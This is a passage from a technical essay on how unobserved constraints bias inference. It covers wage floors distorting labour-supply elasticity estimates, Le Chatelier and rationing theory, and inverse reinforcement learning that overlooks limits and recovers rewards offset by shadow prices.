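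They also depend on Cobb-Douglas production, under which a firm's wage bill grows in proportion to its value added. But after a shock, the unconstrained Portuguese firms' value added rises by 0.300, while their wages and employment together rise by only 0.185. If the model is otherwise right, the revenue added by each extra worker falls faster than Cobb-Douglas implies. A demand-constrained firm would then hire fewer people after a shock, so it would take more such firms to produce the same bias. Using the rate of decline implied by the rent-sharing estimates instead raises the share to between 8 and 9 per cent in both countries, still below Bhuller and colleagues' upper limit of 10 per cent.

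The share could be higher among all firms than among those in the study. The Portuguese and Norwegian samples include only firms that stayed in the data for eight years and kept at least two long-serving employees. Firms that can barely afford the wage floor are probably the most likely to close before then.

### Firms that became constrained

Comparing different firms leaves open whether something other than the wage floor explains their differences. Portugal kept its minimum wage at €485 a month from 2011 to 2014 and then raised it in steps to €557 by 2017, which let Bhuller and colleagues study firms as the rising minimum reached their pay levels. They sorted firms into five groups by average base pay in 2015, allowing a margin of 2.5 per cent around each year's minimum. Within each group, they compared firms whose value added grew quickly between 2015 and 2016 with slower-growing ones.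 The higher minimum affected both, so its direct effect on pay cancels out. Brackets in this table show 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Average base pay in 2015 | Share of firms | Labour supply elasticity | Rent-sharing elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| At or below the 2015 minimum | 9.9% | 19.77 (−3.54 to 43.09) | 0.02 (0.00 to 0.05) |
| Between the 2015 and 2016 minimums | 7.0% | 15.72 (−5.79 to 37.23) | 0.03 (−0.01 to 0.08) |
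| Between the 2016 and 2017 minimums | 6.0% | 8.56 (−1.49 to 18.60) | 0.06 (−0.01 to 0.13) |
| Up to 15% above the 2017 minimum | 16.8% | 5.27 (2.71 to 7.84) | 0.10 (0.06 to 0.14) |
| Higher | 60.2% | 4.66 (3.11 to 6.22) | 0.11 (0.08 to 0.13) |

The labour supply estimates rise steadily the longer the minimum wage has constrained a firm, but the three highest are so imprecise that all their intervals include 5. Those estimates divide by a wage response close to zero, so a tiny change in that response changes them greatly. The rent-sharing elasticity avoids this problem because it divides by the change in value added, which is large in every group. It falls from 0.11 at the best-paying firms to 0.02 at the lowest-paying ones.

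The most useful comparison is between firms that the 2016 increase newly constrained and those that stayed above the minimum. In a separate analysis of 2016 alone, the shock raised wages by 1.7 per cent at unconstrained firms and by 1.1 percentage points less at newly constrained firms, with a standard error of 0.8 points. The difference has the predicted sign and is large relative to the usual pay rise, but it could be due to chance. The steady pattern across the five groups is stronger evidence than this one comparison.

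The researchers found no detectable difference in hiring between the groups. In the 2016 analysis, employment rose by 0.122 at unconstrained firms. The increase was 0.018 larger at newly constrained firms and 0.005 smaller at firms already at the minimum. Both differences are smaller than their standard errors.

Bhuller and colleagues also found that, among firms without a demand shock, the higher wage floor raised hourly pay by 1.7 per cent at the lowest-paying firms and had no detectable effect on their employment. In the model, a higher wage floor makes supply-constrained firms grow, because more people want to work there, and makes demand-constrained firms shrink. These effects could cancel out in a group that contained both kinds of firm.

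### Other explanations for the pattern

Low-paying firms may face a higher elasticity even without a wage floor. If their workers care less about which firm they work for, a small pay rise attracts many people, and the firms would look like the constrained ones in the first table. The evidence from the minimum wage increases makes this less likely in Portugal. Firms just above the 2017 minimum have an elasticity of 5.27, close to the 4.66 of firms that pay much more. If the elasticity fell steadily as pay rose, the gap between those two groups should be larger. There is no similar check for Norway, where covered firms differ from uncovered ones in size and probably in much else.

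Hiring costs are another complication. Bhuller and colleagues cite two 2025 papers, by Dhyne and colleagues and by Chan and colleagues, which show that when changing the size of a workforce is expensive, the power economists observe may not reflect the underlying elasticity. This would not necessarily exaggerate the effect of wage floors, because if constrained firms also have higher hiring costs, those costs limit their employment response and hide part of the floor's effect.

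A more basic objection is that the benchmark elasticities may be wrong. The study treats 5.11 and 2.78 as the true elasticities because it assumes that unconstrained firms employ everyone who wants to work for them at the wage they pay. In a 2026 paper, *Off the Labor Supply Curve*, Diegmann, Müller and Schoefer suggest that departures from the standard model of employer power may better explain why large German firms pay more. If large firms elsewhere can also expand without raising pay, the elasticity at firms far above the minimum is too high, and 14 or 18 per cent understates the total error.

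### Whether hiring replaces the missing pay rises

In Sweden, firms bound by union contracts signed before the Great Recession adjusted to it more through employment than through wages, according to a 2024 study by Olsson that Bhuller and colleagues describe. They also cite a 2015 study by Balsvik, Jensen and Salvanes, which found that competition from Chinese imports reduced manufacturing employment in regions of Norway but did not lower wages. The study attributes this to limits on wage-setting. Both shocks were negative, so the contracts prevented pay cuts instead of making pay rises unnecessary.

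The result is different for South African firms. In *Rent sharing, wage floors, and development* (2023), an earlier version of their study, Budlender and Bassier located the kink in wages separately for each group of firms with its own minimum wage. About 24 per cent of firms were below the kink. Budlender and Bassier then applied the value-added method that Bhuller and colleagues use.

For a given rise in value added, wages responded 29 per cent less at constrained firms than at unconstrained ones, and employment responded 27 per cent less. The share of income going to profits responded almost twice as much. Because the wage and employment responses are smaller by nearly the same proportion, the ratio of employment to wage responses is only about 3 per cent higher at constrained firms, compared with 45 per cent in Portugal and 90 per cent in Norway. The usual estimate of the labour supply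 elasticity would therefore be almost unaffected, as the model predicts when nearly all firms at the floor are supply-constrained.

Budlender and Bassier could not reliably identify a group of demand-constrained firms in their data. They suggest that the least productive firms rarely survive long enough to appear in the data, and that industries with bargained minimum wages tend to have more productive firms in the first place.

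## When blocking one channel raises the response on another

The wage-floor result suggests a parallel argument about people. A firm that cannot respond to a shock through pay may hire more instead, and an economist who overlooks the floor then misjudges how much workers care about wages. If a rule or circumstance limits what a person can do, an observer who overlooks it might misjudge her values in the same way. The argument has four premises:

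1. The constraint prevents the person from responding on the blocked channel.
2. Her response comes out on the open channel instead.
3. The observer takes her responses on both channels to be free.
4. Her preferences would be the same without the constraint.

If all four premises are true, the observer infers a biased utility function. Premises 3 and 4 concern the observer's model and the stability of what people want. Premises 1 and 2 are about behaviour, and economists worked out much of the relevant theory around 1950 while studying short-run production and rationing. That theory supports premise 1 with some exceptions, but supports premise 2 only in special cases.

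### Responses on the blocked channel

A farm that already grows its full quota of tobacco cannot grow more when the price rises, so its measured response is zero. *The Theory and Measurement of Producer Response under Quotas* estimates that without the quota, such farms would have a supply elasticity of about 7, meaning that a 1 per cent higher price would bring about 7 per cent more tobacco.

Some limits have the opposite effect and exaggerate the response on the channel they restrict. Dekel, Quah and Sinander (2022), in *Comparative statics with adjustment costs and the le Chatelier principle*, give an abstract example of an agent who can make large changes but not small ones. The employee on a 40-hour contract could be in this position. After the pay rise she would like to work 42 hours, but the only longer contract on offer is for 43. If she dislikes working an hour too many as much as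 an hour too few, she takes the longer contract, because it is only one hour off what she wants and her present contract is two hours off. Her hours then rise by 3 instead of 2.

### An agent with two activities

To see what happens on the open channel, consider a woman who spends x hours a month running and y hours swimming. She chooses them to maximise

ax + by − ½(x² + y² + 2cxy).

Here a and b are the values of the first hour of each sport, and the squared terms make each further hour worth less than the one before. An hour of one sport lowers the value of an hour of the other by c. The sports are substitutes if c is positive, as when both tire her, and complements if c is negative, so that each makes the other more worthwhile.

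Let a and b be 10 and c be 0.5. An extra hour of running is then worth 10 − x − 0.5y, and she runs until this falls to zero. Swimming follows the same rule, so she does 6.67 hours of each. Now the pool limits its members to 4 hours a month. She swims for 4 hours and runs for 8, since 10 − 8 − 2 = 0.

As an example of complements, suppose a pianist practises for x hours and takes y hours of lessons, with c = −0.5 and everything else the same. Without a limit, she would do 20 hours of each. If her teacher can offer only 4 hours, she practises for 12.

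The table shows how running or practice changes when an activity becomes more valuable, which means that a, b or both rise by 1.

| What becomes more valuable | Running, free to swim | Running, swimming capped | Practice, free to take lessons | Practice, lessons capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running or practice only | +1.33 | +1 | +1.33 | +1 |
| Swimming or lessons only | −0.67 | 0 | +0.67 | 0 |
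| Both activities | +0.67 | +1 | +2 | +1 |

The cap raises the response on the open channel in only one of the six comparisons, the one where both sports become more valuable to the runner. In the other five, the response is too small or missing. That would also mislead an observer, but not in the way premise 2 describes.

Even the one case that fits premise 2 does not work quite as the premise suggests. If the pool heats its water, so that only swimming becomes more valuable, a woman already at the swimming cap does not run more just because she wants to swim more. When both sports become more valuable, she runs an extra hour because running is worth more to her. A woman who could swim freely would run only 0.67 hours more, because she would also swim more, which would leave her less energy for running.

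A simple rule covers the whole table:

capped response − free response = c × (the rise in y that would have occurred without the cap).

When both sports gain, she would have swum 0.67 hours more if swimming had not been blocked, and her running over-responds by half of that, or 0.33 hours. For a change that makes both activities more attractive, the open channel can therefore over-respond only if the activities are substitutes and the blocked one gains enough. With c at 0.5, the value of swimming must rise by more than half as much as the value of running. If the activities are complements, the open one over-responds only to changes that would have reduced the blocked one, such as a change that made practice more useful and lessons much less useful.

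The cap can even reverse the direction in which running responds. If the value of swimming rises by 1 and that of running by 0.25, a woman who could swim freely would run 0.33 hours less, but at the swimming cap she runs 0.25 hours more.

An upper limit also makes her respond differently to improvements in the pool than to declines. No improvement can make her swim more than 4 hours. If the water gets colder, she keeps swimming 4 hours until b has fallen from 10 to 8, because until then she still wants to swim at least that much. Below 8 the cap no longer binds, and her swimming responds fully. An observer could therefore learn more about how much she likes swimming from a large drop in water temperature than from a rise.

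### The Le Chatelier principle

In the first row of the table, only the open activity gains value, and the cap reduces its response from 1.33 to 1 for both the runner and the pianist. This is an example of the Le Chatelier principle, which Paul Samuelson brought into economics from thermodynamics.

Samuelson's Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics* (1970), compares a firm facing higher wages to a balloon being squeezed. Squeezing a balloon heats the air inside. If the surface is insulated, the heat cannot escape, so the balloon shrinks less than if the air could return to room temperature. Similarly, when wages rise, a firm that uses labour and land cuts its workforce by less if its amount of land is fixed than if it can adjust its land at an unchanged rent. The two cuts are equal if labour and land do not affect each other's usefulness.

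Samuelson points out that this holds whether the two inputs are complements or substitutes, and leaves his listeners to work out why. The runner and the pianist illustrate the reason. When running becomes more valuable by 1, the runner first adds an hour. That makes swimming worth 0.5 less, so if she is free to choose, she swims half an hour less. The energy she saves makes running worth another 0.25, so she runs another quarter of an hour, and the process repeats. The total increase is 1 + 0.25 + 0.0625 + ..., or about 1.33 hours. For the pianist, an extra hour of practice makes lessons more useful, and more lessons make practice more useful, again by 0.25. In both cases, the second activity changes in the direction that reinforces the original response, and a cap stops this process after the first step.

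Samuelson's result has a narrow scope. Milgrom and Roberts (1996), in *The LeChatelier Principle*, state it for compensated demand, which is demand after the buyer has received enough money to make up for a price rise. At a point of long-run equilibrium, compensated demand for a good responds more to its own price in the long run than in the short run. The comparison is between derivatives, so it applies only to very small price changes. It does not cover a shock that also changes the value of the blocked activity, which is the case where the runner over-responds.

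Milgrom and Roberts extended the principle to large price changes and to uncompensated demand. Their theorem, as Dekel and colleagues describe it, covers an agent who can adjust some choices freely in the short run and others not at all. Dekel and colleagues allow almost any cost of adjustment, as long as moving a choice back towards its starting point never raises that cost. They assume that the choices are complements and that the change favours more of each. Under these conditions, if the agent starts from a free choice, its best short-run response is between no change and the full long-run response. The pianist's last row shows this pattern, with a free response of 2 and a capped response of 1.

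The same theorem covers the runner when only running gains value. Running and *not* swimming are complements, since each hour out of the pool leaves her more energy to run, and the change favours both. But if swimming gains value too, the change favours running and makes staying out of the pool less attractive. The theorem then no longer applies, and her running can over-respond.

The principle can fail for large changes even when only one price moves. Suppose a bakery has a contract worth £300 a day, which it can fill with two bakers or with one baker and a machine that costs £120 a day to rent. At a daily wage of £80, two bakers leave a profit of £140 and the machine leaves £100, so the bakery employs two. If the wage rises to £160, two bakers would mean a loss of £20, while one baker with the machine still leaves a profit of £20, so the bakery lets one baker go. If it could not get a machine,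 it would still employ two bakers at the old wage, but at the new wage it would give up the contract and let both go. Blocking the machine channel therefore doubles the response on the employment channel.

The machine can replace one baker but is useless without the other. Large changes are hard to predict because inputs can switch between being substitutes and complements in this way. *The Le Chatelier Principle can be 'Expected' to Hold Globally* (1996) shows that no version of the principle can hold for every large change, but that it holds on average under weak conditions on the probabilities used in the averaging. An observer who sees many varied shocks could therefore expect responses on the open channel to be too small on average, but could still be wrong about a particular response.

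### Demand under rationing

A ration is the closest parallel in economics to the limit at the pool. In *The Effects of Rationing on Demand Elasticities*, Tobin and Houthakker (1950) studied how rationing affects demand for the goods people can still buy freely. A smaller ration of one good raises demand for its substitutes and lowers demand for its complements. Rationing also makes demand for the unrationed goods less responsive to their own prices, which is the Le Chatelier effect.

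These two results show that premise 2 conflates two effects. When the pool introduces its limit, the woman's running rises from 6.67 to 8 hours, so running replaces some of the blocked swimming. But once the limit is in place, she responds less than before to a change in the value of running alone, such as an improvement in the paths. An observer who found the first effect could easily assume that the limit makes her respond more to such a change.

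Tobin and Houthakker's results apply where a ration "just bites", meaning that it equals what the household would have bought anyway. Neary and Roberts, in *The Theory of Household Behaviour under Rationing*, published as an article in 1980, extended the analysis to rations that hold people well below what they want. They used virtual prices. A virtual price is the price at which a free household would choose exactly the rationed amount. Demand for the other goods under the ration then equals

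free demand at the virtual price, with income + (virtual price − actual price) × ration.

The added income covers the higher price of the ration, so that the household can still afford everything it bought before.

The runner's virtual price is 2. At 8 hours of running and 4 of swimming, another hour in the pool would be worth 10 − 4 − 4 = 2 to her. This is also the shadow price of the limit, the gain from loosening it slightly. If the pool lifted the limit and charged her the equivalent of 2 per hour, she would still swim 4 hours and run 8. If the value of each sport rises by 1, her virtual price rises to 2.5, so the cap works like a charge that increases whenever she wants to swim more.

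When a ration is tight, cutting it further also has an income effect. Suppose tea is rationed and costs £2 a packet, but someone would pay £5 for another packet. Cutting her ration by one packet gives her £2 to spend elsewhere but takes away tea worth about £5 to her, so she is about £3 worse off. She wants more coffee because she has less tea, but being worse off may lead her to buy less of everything, including coffee. *The Comparative Statics of Quantity Constraints and Conditional Demands* (Whitney and Mackay, 1980) separates these two effects and shows that the income effect depends on how far the ration is from the amount she wants. When the ration equals the amount she would choose without rationing, the last packet is worth only its price to her, so this income effect disappears. *Quantity Constrained Demand Functions* (Latham, 1980) shows that away from that point, Tobin and Houthakker's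 claim about substitutes and complements can fail.

The runner has no such income effect, and the simple rule for her over-response also depends on her particular utility function. In *Functional Forms for Labor Supply and Commodity Demands*, Deaton and Muellbauer (1981) examined a similar rule that several economists had assumed, in which a ration changes demand for other goods in proportion to the gap between the ration and the amount wanted. They proved that the rule is always a good approximation for small gaps, but exact for all gaps only under special preferences. They applied their analysis to people who cannot choose their hours of work, including the unemployed. A higher wage affects what these people buy only by changing their income, whereas people who choose their hours also weigh goods against free time.

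Virtual prices also have practical problems. Podkaminer (1984), in *A Generalized Theory of Household Behavior under Rationing*, objects that Neary and Roberts assume the household must consume its whole ration, although most people can leave part of it unused. The objection matters less once an observer knows which rations bind, but finding that out may require already knowing the preferences the observer hoped to infer. Still, the approach worked on real data when Fleissig and Whitney (2014), in *Estimating demand elasticities under rationing*, studied British households affected by wartime rationing. Estimates of substitution that ignored the rations were misleading, while those based on virtual prices resembled estimates from before the war.

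### When the money has to go somewhere

Unlike the runner, who can do more of one sport without giving up an equal amount of the other, someone with a fixed budget can spend more on one thing only by spending that much less on others. For changes in income, this makes premise 2 true almost by arithmetic. If a household spends 30p of each extra pound on petrol and clothes, the other 70p goes to everything else, including saving. If the government then rations petrol and clothes, the whole extra pound has to go to everything else, so the combined response of the open channels rises from 70p to 100p. Individual goods may still respond less, especially those used with the rationed goods, such as tyres.

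Wartime saving shows the effect on a large scale. According to *Household Behaviour Under Rationing* (2023), personal savings grew substantially during the Second World War in Sweden, Ireland, Britain and the United States, partly because people could not buy many of the goods they wanted. An observer would therefore have been wrong to attribute all of this saving to thrift. Not all of it was postponed shopping either, since fear about the future also raised saving. Households did not spend everything they had saved once the war was over, and some of the money went into housing.

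A fixed budget can also have the opposite effect. If the woman had exactly 12 hours a month for sport and always used them all, the pool's limit would leave her with 8 hours of running. A small change in the value of either sport would then leave her behaviour unchanged.

### Why a wage floor is a special case

An unconstrained firm raises its wage to hire more workers, and the rising cost of each further worker limits how far it expands. Its wage and workforce are therefore linked, unlike separate activities such as running and swimming.

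The wage floor fixes the wage, which would otherwise rise as a firm hires. In the model of Bhuller and colleagues, only diminishing returns then slow a demand-constrained firm's hiring, so it hires more people than an unconstrained firm after the same shock.

This happens only because the floor attracts more applicants than the firm wants. If the law instead froze the wage at an unconstrained firm, it would block the same channel, but the hiring response to a rise in demand would fall to zero. Such a firm already employs everyone willing to work there at its current wage. Supply-constrained firms also have no queue of applicants, so a small shock does not lead them to hire.

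A few limits on people resemble the wage floor. If an electricity company charges more per unit the more a household uses, the rising price restrains the use of air conditioning in a heatwave. A law requiring a flat rate would remove that restraint, so the household would use more air conditioning in response to the heat.

Most limits on people cap a quantity, as a fixed working week does, or remove an option, which is a cap of zero. They do not make it easier to do more of something else. Whether a cap raises the response on the open channel depends on how the person values the two activities together, and the capped choices may not reveal this. Suppose a woman may swim for at most 4 hours and swims all 4. She will run for 8 hours if a is 10 and c is 0.5, if a is 8 and the two sports don't affect each other, or if a is 6 and they are complements with c at −0.5. In all three cases, she runs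 one hour more when the value of running rises by 1. As long as the cap binds, an observer who sees only these choices cannot tell the cases apart, no matter how many months of choices they see.

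## What inverse reinforcement learning recovers when it ignores a constraint

Premise 3 is that the observer assumes the person is free on both channels. An economist who studies a wage floor watches how firms respond to shocks, but in IRL there may be no shocks, only what someone chooses in one setting, month after month. In that case, an observer who overlooks a constraint will infer the wrong reward even if premise 2 is false, because the mistake does not depend on any over-response on the open channel.

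Take the woman whose pool limits her to 4 hours of swimming a month, and who therefore runs for 8. Suppose the observer knows how quickly she tires of each sport, but not a and b, the values she puts on the first hour of running and of swimming. The observer has also never heard of the limit. A free person would add hours of each sport until another hour was worth nothing, so the observer infers

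a = x + 0.5y = 8 + 2 = 10

b = y + 0.5x = 4 + 4 = 8.

The observer's estimate for running is right, because she does stop running when another hour would be worth nothing. She stops swimming at the limit, when another hour would still be worth 2. The observer assumes that hour would be worth nothing too, and so estimates b as 8 instead of 10, an error equal to the shadow price of the limit.

A required minimum causes the opposite error. If her club made her swim at least 8 hours, she would run for 6, and the observer would put b at 11. The observer would also be wrong if the two sports didn't affect each other. She would then run for 10 hours and swim for 4, and the observer would put b at 4.

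If the pool tightens its limit to 3 hours, she runs for 8.5 hours and the inferred b falls to 7.25. The observer concludes that she likes swimming less, although only the pool's rule has changed. An observer who was sure that her tastes were stable would notice that no single b fits both months, and might suspect a hidden limit. If the limit never changed, the observer would not see this mismatch.

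### A perfect fit and a wrong prediction

The inferred values reproduce her behaviour exactly, since someone with no pool limit who valued running at 10 and swimming at 8 would run for 8 hours and swim for 4. They therefore imply that lifting the limit would change nothing, but she would actually do 6.67 hours of each. If a digital assistant used the inferred values to plan her month after the pool dropped its limit, it would keep booking 8 hours of running and 4 of swimming, giving her a utility of 64 instead of 66.67.

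An observer who overlooks the limit does not recover her true values by allowing for some error in her choices. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) grades each candidate reward by how far the observed behaviour falls short of the best behaviour under that reward. For this observer, the inferred values have a shortfall of zero and her true values have a shortfall of 2.67. Values of 10 for running and 6 for swimming, which understate her liking for swimming by 4, also have a shortfall of 2.67, so they are as plausible as her true values on this measure.

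Some predictions from the inferred values are still correct. If the pool announces a limit of 3 hours and the observer hears about it this time, the inferred values correctly imply that she will swim for 3 hours and run for 8.5. Under both her real values and the inferred ones, she would prefer to swim for longer than 3 hours.

Changes elsewhere cause more trouble. Suppose roadworks leave her only 2 hours of running a month. She would now like to swim for 9 hours, but the pool still allows 4. The inferred values predict 7 because they replace the pool's limit with a fixed penalty of 2 per hour of swimming. That penalty was just large enough to keep her at 4 hours in the old circumstances, but it is too small in the new ones. An assistant that relied on these values would try to book 3 hours more than the pool permits.

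This matters more when a limit protects other people. A self-driving car that learned from law-abiding drivers, without being told about speed limits, might infer that people mildly dislike driving fast. It would then break the limit whenever its passenger was in enough of a hurry.

### The general theorem

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the subtraction of a shadow price is not special to this example. They study constrained Markov decision processes, which are the usual IRL environments with fixed limits on one or more running costs. The agent's problem is to

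maximise r·μ − f(μ), subject to Ψ·μ ≤ the limit.

- μ (mu) describes behaviour. It gives the share of time that the agent spends taking each action in each state, with later periods counting for less.
- r is the reward for each action in each state, so r·μ is the average reward.
- f is a penalty, called a regulariser, that favours varied behaviour. If f is the negative of entropy, a measure of how evenly the agent spreads its choices, the result is Boltzmann choice.
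- Ψ (psi) is the cost that each action in each state counts towards the limit.

The theorem states that an agent with reward r behaves under the limit exactly as a free agent would with the reward

r − Ψξ,

where ξ (xi) is the shadow price. If there are several limits, each has its own cost and shadow price, and the shadow price of a slack limit is zero. The runner's problem has the same form. Her r is (10, 10), each hour of swimming counts as 1 towards the limit and each hour of running as 0, and ξ is 2. The subtraction gives (10, 8). The squared terms in her utility function do the job of f.

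The proof replaces the limit with a charge. Suppose the agent may exceed the limit but pays ξ for every unit of cost, and gets back a fixed refund of ξ times the limit. Its objective becomes what mathematicians call the Lagrangian:

r·μ − f(μ) + ξ × (limit − Ψ·μ).

The agent exceeds the limit if the charge is too low, and stays further below it than necessary if the charge is too high. When f is convex and some behaviour stays strictly below every limit, a standard result called strong duality guarantees a charge at which the best constrained behaviour is also a best choice for the charged agent. The refund is the same whatever the agent does, so the charged agent maximises (r − Ψξ)·μ − f(μ). If f is strictly convex, this problem has only one solution, so that solution is the best constrained behaviour.

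Without the regulariser, the last step can fail. In a counterexample from the same paper, one option is worth 1 and the other 0, and the agent may take the better option at most three quarters of the time, which it does. The constraint's shadow price is 1, and subtracting it from the better option's value leaves both options worth 0. An unconstrained agent with that reward would be indifferent between all mixtures of the two, including those that exceed the limit. An observer who assumed perfect optimisation would conclude that the agent did not care which option it took.

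Engineers also use the equivalence in the other direction. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) sets a robot's reward to zero and specifies the task entirely through constraints, whose multipliers are adjusted automatically during training. An observer of such a robot could infer a detailed reward function, although its designers gave it only constraints. Behaviour in a single setting can't show whether an agent dislikes doing something or is restricted from doing it.

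### What an observer who knows about the limit can learn

Suppose a woman eats either fish or soup at a canteen every day, and fish is worth 2 more to her. Under Boltzmann choice she would pick fish 88 per cent of the time, but the canteen allows it on only three days in four on average. An observer who overlooks this rule sees her eat fish three times as often as soup and infers a difference of 1.10, the natural logarithm of 3. This is 0.90 below the true difference, and that gap is the shadow price of the rule. An observer who knows about the rule would avoid this mistake, but still could not tell from her choices that the difference is 2.

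An observer who knows the rule can conclude only that the difference is at least 1.10. If the difference were 5 or 50, she would still eat fish on three days in four. Similarly, an observer who knows about the pool's limit can tell that b is at least 8, but not that it is 10. Both values are only partially identified, and more data would not narrow their ranges.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give the general form of this range. A reward fits if it equals the reward inferred by ignoring the constraints, plus any potential shaping, plus any non-negative multiple of the cost of each constraint that the agent meets exactly. Under Boltzmann choice, potential shaping leaves the reward ambiguous even without constraints, and constraints add a second kind of ambiguity. An observer who overlooks the constraints picks the point in the range where every shadow price is zero.

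A limit can create this ambiguity even when it doesn't bind. If the pool allowed 6.67 hours, exactly what the runner wants, the limit wouldn't change her behaviour. But she would also swim 6.67 hours if she wanted to swim more, so an observer who knew about the limit could conclude only that b was at least 10.

The model of choice matters too. Suppose f is half the sum of the squared shares of days on which a woman eats each dish. If the canteen has no rule and she values fish at 2 more than soup, she eats fish every day. She would do the same for any difference of at least 1, because the share of days on which she eats fish reaches 100% at a difference of 1.

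### When an inferred reward carries over to new conditions

Observers usually want a reward so they can predict or plan for conditions they have not seen. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use a strict definition of transfer, under which all the rewards that fit the original behaviour must lead to the same behaviour in each new setting. They prove that, with entropy regularisation, rewards transfer to all constraints and to every small change in the dynamics (what actions lead to) if and only if the original behaviour identifies the reward up to a constant. A constant is harmless because it adds the same amount to every action in every state. But a reward that differs by potential shaping can mislead once the dynamics change.

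In an environment with more than one state, IRL can meet this standard only if the observer assumes something about the reward in advance. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a condition under which such an assumption is enough. Roughly, the difference between any two distinct rewards that the observer considers possible must not be a combination of potential shaping and constraint costs.

For example, suppose the observer knows that the woman values the first hour of each sport equally. If the observer also knows about the pool's limit, they can infer from her running that a is 10, so b must be 10 as well.

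The same true assumption makes the results worse for an observer who overlooks the limit. No single value can explain 8 hours of one sport and 4 of the other. The standard fitting method picks 9, the value that matches her total of 12 hours, and so predicts 6 hours of each. The estimate for running is now wrong too, and the prediction does not match even her current hours.

### An experiment on a grid

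Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the theory with a simulated agent on a grid of 36 cells. The agent moves up, down, left or right, and 10 per cent of its moves take it to a random neighbouring cell. Two cells have a reward of 0.5 and the rest have none. The agent may spend at most 2 per cent of its discounted time in each of two rectangular areas.

They then inferred the reward from the agent's exact behaviour, so none of the error comes from a shortage of data. Some versions of the method included the limits and others left them out. Some allowed rewards only on the 20 cells around the edge, which satisfies the condition for transfer, and others allowed them on all 36, which doesn't. The table shows how well an agent trained on each inferred reward matched the original agent, both under the old limits and with them lifted. "Time misplaced" is the share of discounted time that the two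 agents spend differently, and "loss" is how far the trained agent falls short on the original agent's objective.

| Limits | Cells allowed a reward | Time misplaced, old limits | Loss, old limits | Time misplaced, limits lifted | Loss, limits lifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 20 | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Known | 36 | 0% | 0 | 1% | 0.002 |
| Ignored | 20 | 5% | 0.10 | 12% | 0.29 |
| Ignored | 36 | 0.5% | 0.01 | 14% | 0.59 |

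Among the versions that ignored the limits, the one that allowed rewards on every cell fitted the old behaviour about ten times better than the one that allowed them on only 20 cells, but it did twice as badly once the limits were gone. It could imitate the limits by giving the restricted areas negative rewards, so a good fit isn't evidence that no constraint has been overlooked. The theorem implies that this version could have fitted perfectly, so the remaining 0.5 per cent probably comes from the numerical search. The 20-cell version could not imitate the limits as well, and its poor fit at least hinted that something was missing.

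The version that was given the limits and could place rewards on all 36 cells did better than the theory guaranteed. Infinitely many rewards fitted the behaviour, and some would have transferred badly.

In a second test, the methods learned from 10 to 10,000 recorded paths, and the size of the reward was capped. Methods that accounted for the limits came closer to the agent's behaviour as the data grew, while those that ignored the limits stayed far from it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour think the cap restricted the rewards too much for them to imitate the limits. A version of the cap that favours rewards on only a few cells brought the inferred reward closer to the truth, whether or not the method accounted for the limits. This agent's true reward was in fact concentrated on a few cells, but a person's might not be so concentrated.

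### Seeing the same agent in several environments

Earlier work had shown that when one environment cannot identify the reward, two can, if they differ in the right way and the observer knows the agent's behaviour exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that this can fail when the observer has only a sample of the behaviour. In their example, an agent prefers one of two states, but its actions have almost no effect on which state comes next. The exact opposite of its true reward then fits its behaviour almost perfectly in both environments. If a machine acting on the inferred reward later gained control over its movements, it would leave the state the agent prefers whenever it could.

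The two environments therefore have to differ substantially. The 2024 paper measures the difference as an angle between the sets of reward changes that can't be detected from behavior in each environment. When the angle is small, halving it roughly quadruples the bound on the error in a new environment. In a simulation with two agents facing winds from different directions, stronger winds made the environments more different and the inferred reward more reliable.

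*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) lets the observer choose the environments. Its bound on the error in a new environment has two parts, one of which shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The other depends on aspects of the reward that matter in the new environment but do not affect behaviour in any of the old ones. More demonstrations in the old environments do not reduce this second part.

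In one of their tests, the observer could watch an agent in any of 100 mazes. When the observer chose the most informative maze each time, it needed 20 demonstrations to reach the accuracy it reached with 100 when it cycled through the mazes. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An agent in such a maze wanders evenly, which shows that it has no preference among the cells it can still reach. Constraints can be informative when the observer knows about them, and this observer knew where every wall was.

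In another test, IRL from a single environment transferred worse than copying the agent's behaviour. Its worst loss across 1,000 new environments averaged 0.24, compared with 0.20 for copying and 0.13 for the best active method. These results suggest that IRL needs varied evidence to help when conditions change, which is when inferring a reward is supposed to help.

None of these guarantees covers limits that the observer has overlooked. Villin and colleagues do allow for an agent that falls short of its best behaviour, with an extra error proportional to the shortfall. Someone who obeys an overlooked limit would count as such an agent. The runner's shortfall is 2.67, the utility she loses because of the pool's limit. The guarantee is therefore weakest when the overlooked limit most reduces the person's utility.

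### Choosing among the rewards that fit

A planner may have to act before it knows which reward is correct. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, consider a planner that must apply what it learned to a new environment, possibly with an added limit on cost. It could pick any reward that fits the observed behaviour, plan for the worst of those rewards, or use their average. They favour the average because picking any reward that fits is often too optimistic and planning for the worst can be too cautious.

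The average depends on which rewards the planner initially treats as possible. If it treated every value of the runner's b from 8 to 12 as equally likely, it would use 10 and get her plan exactly right. If the range included every value from 8 to 20, it would use 14 and book far too much swimming. Lazzati and Metelli also show that a common starting point, which treats all rewards within fixed bounds as equally likely, makes some patterns of behaviour more probable than others before the planner has any data. They propose alternatives that avoid this bias, but a planner still has to set bounds on the rewards.

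Adding a restriction is also easier to test than removing one. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a simulated recommendation service that hid more and more of each user's favourite genre, which pushed users into situations outside the original data. For every 10-percentage-point rise in the time users spent in such situations, rewards learned by two existing methods lost about 17 percentage points of the achievable return. A method that learned many users' rewards together showed no clear loss. However, all the methods learned from users who could still choose their favourites, which an observer who has overlooked a constraint never sees.

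The tighter the limit, the stronger the dislike the observer wrongly infers. If the canteen served fish on only one day in four, the observer would infer that soup was worth 1.10 more than fish, when fish is actually worth 2 more than soup. At one day in a hundred, the inferred advantage of soup would be 4.6. If the canteen never served fish, no finite dislike could explain her choices, because under Boltzmann choice a person sometimes picks every option she has.

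## Unavailable options mistaken for rejected ones

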